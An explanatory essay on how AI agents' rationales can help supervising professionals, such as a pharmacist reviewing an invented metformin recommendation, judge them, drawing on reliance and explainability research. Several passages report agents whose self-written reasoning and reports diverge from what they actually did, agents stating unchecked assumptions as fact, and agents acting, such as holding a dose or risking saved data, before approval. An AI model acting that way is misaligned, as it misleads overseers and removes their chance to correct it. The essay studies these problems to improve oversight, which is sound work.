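# Short explanations for AI agents' recommendations: what a supervising professional needs in order to judge them

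## What a rationale is and who reads it

An AI *agent* is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes several steps on its own (searching, reading records, running code) before it recommends something or acts. Agents now propose diagnoses, treatments, analyses, rejections of applications and changes to software. The agent's *supervisor* is the doctor, analyst, examiner or engineer who still has to accept, change or reject the proposal, and who answers for the result. The agent usually attaches a short explanation in plain language, called the *rationale*, to its recommendation, and a busy supervisor may read little else.

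The agent works in a loop. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for paediatricians, gives the example of a doctor who asks which medicines to reconsider in a patient with a prolonged QT interval, an abnormality on the electrocardiogram. The model writes a thought (it needs the patient's drug list), performs an action (it opens the chart) and receives an observation (the list). It then repeats the loop to look up which drugs prolong the interval. The doctor sees these steps only if the software displays them.

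### The metformin case

In an invented case, a 71-year-old man with type 2 diabetes is in hospital after a fall. He takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a common diabetes drug, twice a day. His eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, was 58 four months ago and 38 this morning. The hospital's pharmacy agent has read his laboratory results, drug list and admission note, but not the imaging schedule. It recommends stopping metformin because his kidney function has fallen, and it has already put tonight's dose on hold. A pharmacist has about a minute to accept or reject the recommendation.

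The medical details in the case are real. Poor kidney function raises the risk that a patient on metformin develops lactic acidosis, a potentially deadly build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The FDA (2016), the US drug regulator, therefore made manufacturers rule out the drug below an eGFR of 30. If the eGFR of a patient already on metformin falls below 45, the prescriber only has to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. *Diabetes Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (de Boer, Khunti and colleagues, 2022), a consensus report from two expert bodies, recommends cutting the dose to 1,000 mg a day when eGFR is between 30 and 44, which would halve this man's dose. It also notes that kidney readings vary within the same person, which is why doctors want at least three months of abnormal values before they diagnose chronic kidney disease.

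At an eGFR of 38, stopping the drug and halving it are both reasonable. This makes the decision a *judgement call*, meaning that the evidence supports more than one defensible option. An upcoming scan with iodinated contrast dye could settle it, because the FDA's instructions are to stop metformin at or before the scan for anyone with an eGFR between 30 and 60, and to check the kidneys again 48 hours later. The agent did not open the schedule, which would list any such scan.

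Agents with this sort of reach exist, at least in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that could request tests, interpret the results, prescribe medicines and decide on admission or discharge within a sandboxed health record. The single minute is also realistic. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed two junior pharmacists in a Chinese teaching hospital on 213 prescriptions in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. The pharmacists averaged 2.33 minutes per prescription unaided and 1.12 minutes when a language model had already set out the problem, the evidence and a recommended action. None of those prescriptions contained a confirmed contraindication, so the study doesn't show whether a minute is enough for a case like this one.

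### The reader

A pharmacist who reads an agent's recommendation already knows what metformin is. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, a hospital pharmacist verifying an order already considers the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other drugs, along with the dose, route, frequency and duration. She lacks knowledge of this patient and of what the agent did before it made its recommendation. She also bears responsibility that the agent does not. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want accountability to stay with the health system and the professionals who authorise a treatment, but they consider it unfair to hold pharmacists accountable if they have no power to restrict or suspend the AI system.

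She could check everything herself, but each recommendation has a *verification cost*, the time and effort needed to find out whether it is right. In *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts*, a study of alerts about duplicate opioid orders, a pharmacist needed about 5 minutes to assess and document an alert that called for no action, 7 minutes if she discontinued an order, and 21 if she had to contact a doctor or nurse. These figures cover more work than the one-minute reviews in China, including the paperwork, but they show how easily a real check can exceed the time available. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that checking an agent can even take longer than doing the task oneself. A rationale is worth having if it reduces verification cost without making the pharmacist worse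 at spotting errors.

### Four ways the minute can end

If a repeat blood test shows an eGFR of 27, stopping metformin was right. Stopping was wrong if the repeat shows 56 and no scan is planned, because the low reading was temporary and the man loses a drug that was controlling his blood sugar. The pharmacist can accept or reject the recommendation in either case.

| | Pharmacist accepts, metformin stops | Pharmacist rejects, metformin continues |
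|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right (repeat eGFR 27) | Appropriate reliance: the patient avoids a dangerous drug | Under-reliance: the patient stays at risk of lactic acidosis |
| Recommendation wrong (repeat eGFR 56) | Over-reliance: the patient loses a useful drug | Appropriate reliance: the patient keeps a useful drug |

*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that this takes an ability to tell good advice from bad. One case cannot show whether the pharmacist has this ability, because someone who accepts everything looks excellent as long as the agent is right. Her trust in the agent doesn't show it either, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. If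 the repeat test comes back at 38 again, the case doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, because the right answer is a judgement call. Experiments usually avoid this problem by choosing cases with a known answer, so judgement calls are under-studied.

Ideally, human supervision achieves *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together decide better than either alone. Suppose there are 100 cases with two options each, stop or continue, and the agent alone gets 90 right while the pharmacist alone gets 85. If she accepts every recommendation, the pair gets 90, and the minute she spends on each case adds nothing. If she catches five of the agent's ten errors and never overrules a correct recommendation, the pair gets 95. If she also rejects five of the 90 correct recommendations, the pair is back to 90. So when an agent is accurate, an explanation that merely makes the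 supervisor more suspicious can easily make the pair's decisions worse.

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found 22 that met their criteria. Novices took part in 20 of them, and only two included people with expertise in the domain or in AI. Most of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from people without the pharmacist's expertise.

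### Five things people call an explanation

The "explanation" on the pharmacist's screen could take several forms. One is a list of inputs, each scored by how much it influenced the output. The eGFR might score high, the patient's age lower and the dose lowest. Another is a confidence figure, say 90%. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answer is right, so that nine in ten of the recommendations marked 90% are correct. A calibrated figure helps her decide which cases to examine more closely, but not what to look for in them.

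A written reason, the rationale proper, does give her a clue, but it is also the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing. A rationale is *faithful* if it states what actually produced the recommendation, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. "Kidney function has fallen" is plausible. An engineer can probe whether it is faithful with a *counterfactual test*, which changes one fact in the input (here, the eGFR from 38 back to 58) and checks whether the recommendation changes as the rationale implies. If the agent still recommends stopping the drug, the fall in kidney function was at least not necessary to its answer. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, since the agent might truthfully report that it relied on one low reading, which might be a bad basis for stopping the drug.

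Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes on its way to an answer. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) class this text as self-reported and warn that it can diverge from what drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or stored memory dominate the later steps.

An *action trace* is a full or summarized record of the steps an agent took, such as "opened laboratory results at 9:02, opened drug list, placed hold on evening dose." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, usefully distinguish an agent's stated plan and final report, which the model writes, from the log of its tool calls, which the surrounding software records as they happen. The display that a user sees often mixes the model's writing with the log. In the systems that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe, the trace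 includes planned steps, descriptions of actions with their supposed motives, summaries, citations and screenshots, so much of it is written by the model.

A rationale can draw on all of these, but the log is the best source because the pharmacist can open the laboratory result it points to. A confidence figure belongs in a rationale only if someone has checked its calibration. Step-by-step reasoning may suggest what mattered, but later tests of models show why it cannot serve as proof.

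*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that relies on the agent's log. The software splits the user's goal into requirements. For each one, it records whether the agent acted as if the requirement were settled, whether the agent's own text supports that, and whether anything returned by a tool supports it. It counts a requirement as settled only if it can point to a specific place in the log. In the metformin case, it would show that the agent acted on "no contrast scan is planned" without any evidence, and a rationale based on these results could include that fact. The method checks only whether the account matches the log, not whether stopping metformin is correct.

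*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which shows that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The countermeasure, *cognitive forcing*, requires the supervisor to form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation or rationale. The pharmacist would first look at the two eGFR values and enter "stop", "halve" or "continue", which would use up part of her minute.

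### What an agent adds

Explaining a single prediction is comparatively simple, because the model maps a fixed input *x* to an output *y* = *f*(*x*) and the explanation has to identify which parts of *x* mattered. Chaduvula and colleagues contrast this with explaining an agent's trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and observations (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, …) in which each action affects what the agent sees next. In their experiments, scores for influential inputs gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task. On agent tasks, such scores could show which broad habits went with success over many runs but could not reliably show what went wrong in a particular run, whereas checking the traces could. A language model carried out these checks and found that agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

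A more serious problem is that the agent helps choose its own input, *x*. Scores for the eGFR, age and dose cannot show that the agent never opened the imaging schedule, because the schedule was not an input. A rationale that faithfully lists everything the agent used would also omit the schedule, unless it listed what the agent had not looked at.

An agent fills gaps with assumptions as it works. The agent in our example assumed that one low reading meant a lasting decline. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records during a data analysis, which changes the population the result describes. Such a choice may be sensible, but the user may still want to make it themselves.

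The agent may also have acted already. Sun and colleagues include a case in which an agent cleaning up a session put saved data at risk, though the user wanted to keep it. In the hospital example, the agent has already put tonight's metformin dose on hold. If the pharmacist rejects the recommendation without knowing this, the man may still miss his dose.

Most of this will not fit into a rationale of a few sentences. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final reports with logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Their method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence covering ten similar edits counted as one, and the true coverage is probably higher. Summaries are meant to leave things out, but at present the agent chooses what to include.

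### From MYCIN to models that write their own reasons

The wish for machine advice that a professional can question goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections by chaining together if-then rules taken from experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command, RULE, which printed the rule the program was working on. The team translated the rules into English, and Randy Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program lists what it has already established about the organism and prints the rule it is applying: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly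 suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up the chain of goals, and HOW moves down it, sometimes to the reply "You said so." These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program printed the rules it was running. But they were often thin, because MYCIN held no knowledge of why a rule was true. This mattered most to students, who did not already know the medicine. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

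Modern machine learning broke the link between a program's explanation and its workings, because a neural network has no readable rules to print. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date the field's formal start to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on the problem and the EU adopted its data protection regulation, which they interpret as containing a right to explanation. The popular tools of the period explained predictions after the fact. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate which inputs mattered, and Grad-CAM marks the influential regions of an image. Afroogh and colleagues criticise the results harshly, partly on the logical ground that a simple model that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary, so some gap between the two is unavoidable. Large language models then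 made explanations easy to produce. A model asked for its reasons writes them fluently, in the vocabulary of the pharmacist's own profession, but it lacks the mechanism that tied MYCIN's explanations to its rules.

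## What theory says an explanation can add

The pharmacist with one minute has to choose which recommendations to check. A check is worth making when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches the error, *L* is the loss if the error passes, and *c* is the time the check takes. The left side is the loss she expects the check to prevent. Suppose she thinks one recommendation in twenty is wrong, and a full check takes six minutes and catches nine errors in ten. The check is then worthwhile if the loss from an error is equivalent to more than 6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9), or about 133 minutes of her time. Measuring harm to a patient in minutes is crude, but it puts both sides in the same unit.

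A useful rationale raises *d* or lowers *c*, for example by citing this morning's eGFR as the basis for the decision and linking to the result. A merely plausible rationale lowers *q*. She reads a fluent account of failing kidneys, feels reassured and moves on, but the agent is wrong as often as before. If her *q* drops from 5% to 1%, an error has to be as bad as losing about 667 minutes before a full check seems worthwhile. Lowering *q* is a problem when it falls equally for right and wrong recommendations, but not when a calibrated confidence figure lowers it for those that really are safer.

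### Two hundred recommendations

In an invented example, an agent makes 200 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Full checks take 6 minutes each and catch 9 of the errors. Checks guided by a pointer to the deciding fact take 1 minute each and catch 7, because some errors are elsewhere. Reading a fluent explanation without opening any of the sources also takes 1 minute per recommendation and catches 1 error.

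| | Time for all 200 | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 20 hours | 9 | 1 | 133 |
| Check guided by a pointer | 3 hours 20 minutes | 7 | 3 | 29 |
| Reading a fluent story | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 | 9 | 200 |

The story takes the most time per error caught, more even than the full check, because reading it takes time too. Going from guided to full checks catches two more errors but takes another 16 hours 40 minutes, or 500 minutes per extra error. That is little time to spend catching an error that could kill someone, but a lot for one that would lead to an unnecessary blood test.

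These figures leave out any right recommendations that the supervisor wrongly rejects, which would offset some of the errors caught.

### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can check a highlighted route by following it and looking for walls. The paper compares this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take very long to find but are quick to check. When the AI does the search and the person checks the result, the pair can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

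Most explanations don't work like this. If a program highlights the words that led it to classify a film review as positive, the reader learns something about the program but still has to read the review. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, the pair achieved complementary performance. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not achieve it, and in the remaining three, the pair also achieved it without the explanations. The pattern is impressive, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

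Even a maze allows only partial verification. If the AI's route crosses a wall, its argument fails, but another route may still lead to the exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one valid route isn't enough to answer it. Fok and Weld guess that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, although the reader would still have to trust that each route was the shortest. The metformin decision resembles the maze with three exits. A link to the eGFR of 38 lets the pharmacist verify that the reading is low, but it doesn't show that stopping the drug is better than halving the dose.

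Their argument also makes faithfulness less important. Suppose the agent's recommendation came from a habit of stopping drugs in old people, and it cited the eGFR afterwards. The pharmacist can still open the eGFR result and judge the recommendation herself. This seems right for a single decision, but faithfulness matters more over hundreds of decisions, because faithful accounts help her learn where the agent tends to go wrong.

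In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) regard over-reliance as a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. They built mazes and tested people on them in five experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its highlighted route went through a wall.

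In the first experiment, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones (50 × 50 squares), which were laborious to solve alone. In the second, people given written directions ("left, up, right") instead over-relied more than with the highlighted route, and about as much as with no explanation. In the third, one version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw it. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, participants gave up more pay to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

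These results fit the inequality. Highlighting lowers *c* when the maze is hard, the blue line raises *d*, and the bonus raises the stakes. But the researchers tried to neutralise trust by withholding the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during the main task, so the experiments don't show how far a fluent explanation can lower *q*. The result for written directions casts some doubt on rationales, which are also text, but a long list of turns is unusually tedious text, and "eGFR 38 this morning" takes seconds to check. A more serious doubt is that a careful reader could always find the error in a wrong explanation in these experiments, which isn't true of agents' rationales.

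### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

Fok and Weld define appropriate reliance as *strategy-graded*, which means accepting a recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would. They reject the usual definition, which depends on how the pharmacist's decision turns out. If the AI is correct 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, they argue, accepting its advice is sensible even on the rare occasion when it proves wrong.

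Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn a similar idea into something measurable. They look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four scores:

- *R*∅ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall.
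- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to pick between the two answers in each case.
- *R*ᵐ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI as often as the real person did, but may choose the cases.
- *B* is the real person's score.

The possible gain from teamwork is Δ = *R* − *R*∅. The *reliance loss*, (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/Δ, comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss*, (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/Δ, comes from siding with it in the wrong cases.

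Suppose two pharmacists each initially disagree with the agent in 40 cases with two options. The agent is right in 30 of them, and the records contain enough to tell which. An ideal decision-maker gets all 40 right, and always following the agent gets 30, so Δ is 10. The first pharmacist always follows the agent and scores 30, so her reliance loss is 1 and her discrimination loss is 0. The second follows the agent 30 times, which is the ideal number, but she follows it in six cases where it is wrong and overrules it in six where it is right. She scores 28, which is worse than always following the agent. Her reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 1.2.

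Real people seem to resemble the second pharmacist. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. They had, but over-reliance accounted for little of the loss, most of which was discrimination loss. A standing warning that "AI can make mistakes" would therefore have helped participants little, since it may change how often people accept recommendations but doesn't show them which ones to reject.

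### What an ideal reader could learn

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that at first looks fatal to explanations. Take a reader who has all the facts of a case, *x*, and the model's prediction, *ŷ*. An explanation *z* computed from *x* and *ŷ* is completely determined by them, so it cannot change what an ideal reader believes about the true state *s*, such as whether the kidneys are lastingly damaged:

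*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

With the same beliefs, she makes the same choices and gets the same expected score. If *x* includes all of the model's input, the prediction adds nothing either.

The ideal reader, however, knows how every combination of facts relates to the outcome and works it out without effort. Her *c* is zero, so a rationale cannot reduce it, but it could save effort for a pharmacist who has only a minute. The proof shows that an explanation of this kind can only help people use information they already have in principle. It may do so by making a connection easier to see, which is how a list of influential inputs is supposed to work.

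An empty explanation can also raise scores. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, highlighting random words raised participants' accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for highlighting words chosen to show what had influenced the AI. The AI was much better at the task than the participants, so the random highlights probably worked by making people follow it more. If so, they lowered *q*, as the fluent story does, and lowering it happened to help here.

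The same paper disputes Fok and Weld's claim, arguing that an explanation can help without verifying anything. For instance, it can indicate that the model is unreliable, which leads people to use their own knowledge. Fok and Weld's "only" does seem too strong, since such a warning corrects *q*, whereas verification works through *c* and *d*. But a general warning about the model leaves the pharmacist to find the error herself.

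The proof assumes that the reader has everything the explanation draws on, so it may not apply to an agent's rationale. Suppose the admission note in the metformin case mentions two days of vomiting, which can lower eGFR temporarily. The agent has read the note and the pharmacist has not. If the rationale mentions the vomiting, even an ideal reader in her position learns something about the patient. She also learns something if the rationale states that the agent never opened the imaging schedule, or that the agent assumed one low reading meant a lasting decline, because she could not work out either fact from the patient's record.

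The escape is only partial. Once a pharmacist has read the agent's full log, a summary can save her time but can't give her new information. A rationale that repeats the eGFR already on her screen adds no information either, and may do harm. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation. One possible error is *correlation neglect*, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. If the pharmacist worries about the eGFR of 38, and then feels confirmed because the agent flagged the same reading, she has counted it twice.

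New information also has to be true. If an agent writes "no scan is planned" without checking, an ideal reader who knew this would learn nothing about scans from the sentence, but a real reader would probably believe it.

A rationale should favour information the supervisor hasn't already used. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the added value of a piece of information as the gain an ideal decision-maker would get from combining it with the person's existing decisions. If the pharmacist's decisions already reflect the eGFR, its added value is near zero. They modified SHAP, a common method for scoring how much each input influenced a prediction, to highlight information people have missed. In an online experiment, showing people these scores alongside the standard ones reduced errors more than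 showing the standard ones alone. The participants weren't professionals, who presumably miss different things.

### Why this option and not that one

People who ask "why?" often mean "why this instead of that?" A *contrastive explanation* answers the second question by giving the reason the system chose one option over an alternative, called the *foil*. In the pharmacist's case, the low eGFR explains why the system recommends stopping metformin. It doesn't explain why stopping is better than halving the dose, because a low eGFR supports both. That explanation has to include another reason, such as the possibility that the kidneys are still getting worse.

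Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, considers this an improvement but objects that the system still tries to persuade, arguing for its own choice and against every other. He contrasts two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence, and calls this approach *evaluative AI*.

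Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The software narrows them to three without recommending one, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an entirely open mind did not do much better.

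Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea and found that evidence for and against hypotheses led to more accurate decisions and less reliance than recommendations did, but slightly more under-reliance. Weighing the evidence also takes more effort. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with substantial stakes and time to explore, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller's limits exclude a pharmacist who has a queue of orders and a minute for each.

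She could still get part of the benefit. An agent can recommend stopping metformin and add that there is only one low reading, that halving the dose is also accepted practice, and that the drug has been controlling the man's blood sugar. The recommendation would still have the anchoring effect that Miller wants to avoid, but she would have facts to test it against.

### Better agents make checking harder to motivate

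Everything so far assumes that the supervisor wants to catch errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what it costs an employer to ensure this, and found that careful oversight becomes more expensive to motivate as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises.

Suppose the hospital pays a bonus *b* whenever the final decision is right. If the agent errs with probability *q* and the pharmacist accepts without checking, she earns the bonus with probability 1 − *q*. If she checks, and catches an error with probability *d*, this rises to 1 − *q*(1 − *d*). Checking therefore raises her expected bonus by *q* × *d* × *b*, and she will do it only if that exceeds *c*, the cost of her time. With six-minute checks that catch nine errors in ten, the bonus must be worth 133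 minutes' pay when one recommendation in 20 is wrong, 667 minutes' when it is one in 100, and 111 hours' when it is one in 1,000. The hospital also pays the bonus almost every time, because almost every recommendation is right whether or not she checks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI improves.

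Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar mechanism in a separate model of investment projects. In that model, better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the worker must be paid more.

It is unclear how far this applies to pharmacists. They don't work for bonuses of this kind, and they already bear part of *L* because they could lose their licence and they care about their patients. Bastani and Cachon's result also concerns incentives in a model, not the observed behaviour of professionals. But anyone who has checked a long run of correct answers will recognise the problem, and according to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

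Better incentives help somewhat. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people and AI achieved better joint results when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement should add most, but the bonuses also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. A good rationale helps by making the check quicker. With the one-minute guided check, the bonus needed at an error rate of one in 100 falls from 667 minutes' pay to 143, though it still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

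Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If 8 of the 10 errors in the earlier example fell within a recognisable group of 20 recommendations, full checks on those 20 would take two hours and catch about 7 errors, as many as guided checks on all 200. Software can't always identify the group by itself. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that assigning cases to a person or a model requires knowing where each does better, and that this is impossible when the person relies on information the assigning system cannot observe. A pharmacist who has just spoken to the patient has such information. If the rationale lists the information the agent used, she can notice what is missing.

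### When nobody knows the right answer

The checking inequality needs errors, and a judgement call may not contain one. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ask what could justify relying on a recommendation when no correct answer is available to compare it with. They propose *epistemic warrant*, a measure of how widely a recommendation remains supported when the circumstances vary. Since nobody can observe warrant directly, they estimate it with a *reliance certificate*, which puts the model through four levels of tests. For the choice between stopping and halving metformin, the tests might look like this:

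| Test | What changes | If the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the model answers the same question several times | No warrant |
| T1 | The wording, or the order of the two options | No warrant |
| T2 | A detail that narrows the case, such as a stable repeat reading | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | The setting, such as an outpatient with the same readings | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives all four has *strong warrant*.

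Vardi and Sedoc validated the certificate on 100 two-option questions and another 40 that experts had either sorted by expected warrant or checked. On those 40, the average certificate level never fell as the expected level rose in any of six models, and the upward trend was statistically significant in five. Independent people also agreed more with recommendations that had stronger certificates, and this relationship was statistically significant for six of seven models. The certificate carried information beyond the model's stated confidence.

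The method can't detect a stable prejudice. A model that always recommends stopping drugs would earn strong warrant for stopping metformin. Agreement among people gives some protection, but people can share a prejudice too. The method also relies on another language model to generate the variations, and if none of them includes a contrast scan, the certificate won't reflect one. Vardi and Sedoc tested answers to written questions, not agents that gather their own facts.

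The label is probably less useful to a supervisor than the variation that changed the answer. Suppose the agent switches from stopping a drug to halving its dose when the repeat reading is stable and no scan is booked. If the rationale includes both conditions, the pharmacist has two facts to look up, even though neither she nor the agent can say which option is correct.

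## What professionals ask for and what the law demands

If the theory is right, a rationale helps when it gives the supervisor facts that are new to her or quick to check. Doctors, graders and scientists who describe what they want from AI systems ask for many such facts, but also for things that may only make them feel better informed. Lawmakers also require explanations, some of which are for the patient or the loan applicant, not the supervisor.

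### Doctors, graders and scientists

Before language models wrote fluent explanations, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten doctors at a Toronto children's hospital what they expected of an explanation, and reported the answers in *What Clinicians Want*. Six of the doctors worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm warning that a patient they had not been worried about would soon have a cardiac arrest. The emergency doctors imagined a patient who seemed well but whom a model had ranked as high-risk.

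The doctors wanted to see which variables had led to the prediction for each patient, so that they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted a certainty score, and suggested that the software alert them only when certainty was very high, because they already had too many alarms. They wanted to know how changes in the patient's readings had influenced the prediction, and what the model's limitations were, for example if it had not used part of the patient's history. They thought that seeing similar past patients, which researchers often propose, might help with a diagnosis but had little appeal for people short of time.

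For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science supervised an AI that had marked students' answers, and then discussed the job. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark, but soon realised this was hopeless. They then looked for subsets worth checking, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students whom a harsh mark would fail.

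In a second session, the participants drew the interface they wanted. Every group brought up confidence scores, and one participant would start with the marks that had the lowest confidence, "where they need me most". Three groups wanted the software to highlight the parts of an answer that determined the mark. Others asked to see the AI's accuracy, its general grading policy or the steps that led to a mark.

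The most recent interviews are about agents. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds research agents itself, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Several check AI-generated answers against the original publications. They worry about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it accessed. Even a correct result may be unusable if the agent opened confidential files without permission, so a rationale that only justifies the answer would leave out part of what these scientists care about.

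All three groups wanted to see the evidence behind a result, such as a vital sign, a sentence in a student's answer or a published paper. Doctors and graders asked for confidence scores. Doctors and scientists wanted to know what the system had left out, and graders and scientists wanted to know how it had reached its result. Interest in the process is probably growing as agents replace models that had few steps to report. In the metformin case, these requests would cover the eGFR of 38, a measure of how often such recommendations are right, the imaging schedule that the agent never opened, and the hold it has already placed on tonight's dose.

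### Whether supervision can replace explanation

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of 30 academics and practitioners whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Many of them feared that a supervisor who doesn't know why a system reached its conclusion will approve it without scrutiny.

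The result is less impressive than it looks because of how the statement is worded. If oversight counts as effective only when the supervisor understands the system, it needs explanations by definition. The pharmacist can also catch a bad recommendation without an explanation, if she has time to work through the case herself. One panellist, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, accepted that an explanation sometimes isn't possible and that strong oversight and domain expertise must then take its place. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management went further and called AI explainability "a fallacy", because the systems have become too complex.

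The article's practical recommendations overlap with the interviews. It recommends that systems produce evidence for or against a result, detailed logs and confidence scores, and that they flag decisions for escalation. It also recommends comparing how often people reject recommendations in practice with how often they did so in testing. If pharmacists rejected 8% of recommendations in a trial and reject 1% a year later, the agent may have improved, or the pharmacists may have stopped checking. The hospital would have reason to investigate, since the rate alone doesn't show which happened.

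### Preferences and performance

These groups are small and unusual. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose doctors who already knew about machine learning, and half of the graders were bachelor's or master's students. Ai2 found its scientists through a network from its earlier survey work. The MIT panelists are experts on AI strategy, not people who approve an agent's recommendations all day. Small samples can still show what kinds of things people want, but not how common each wish is.

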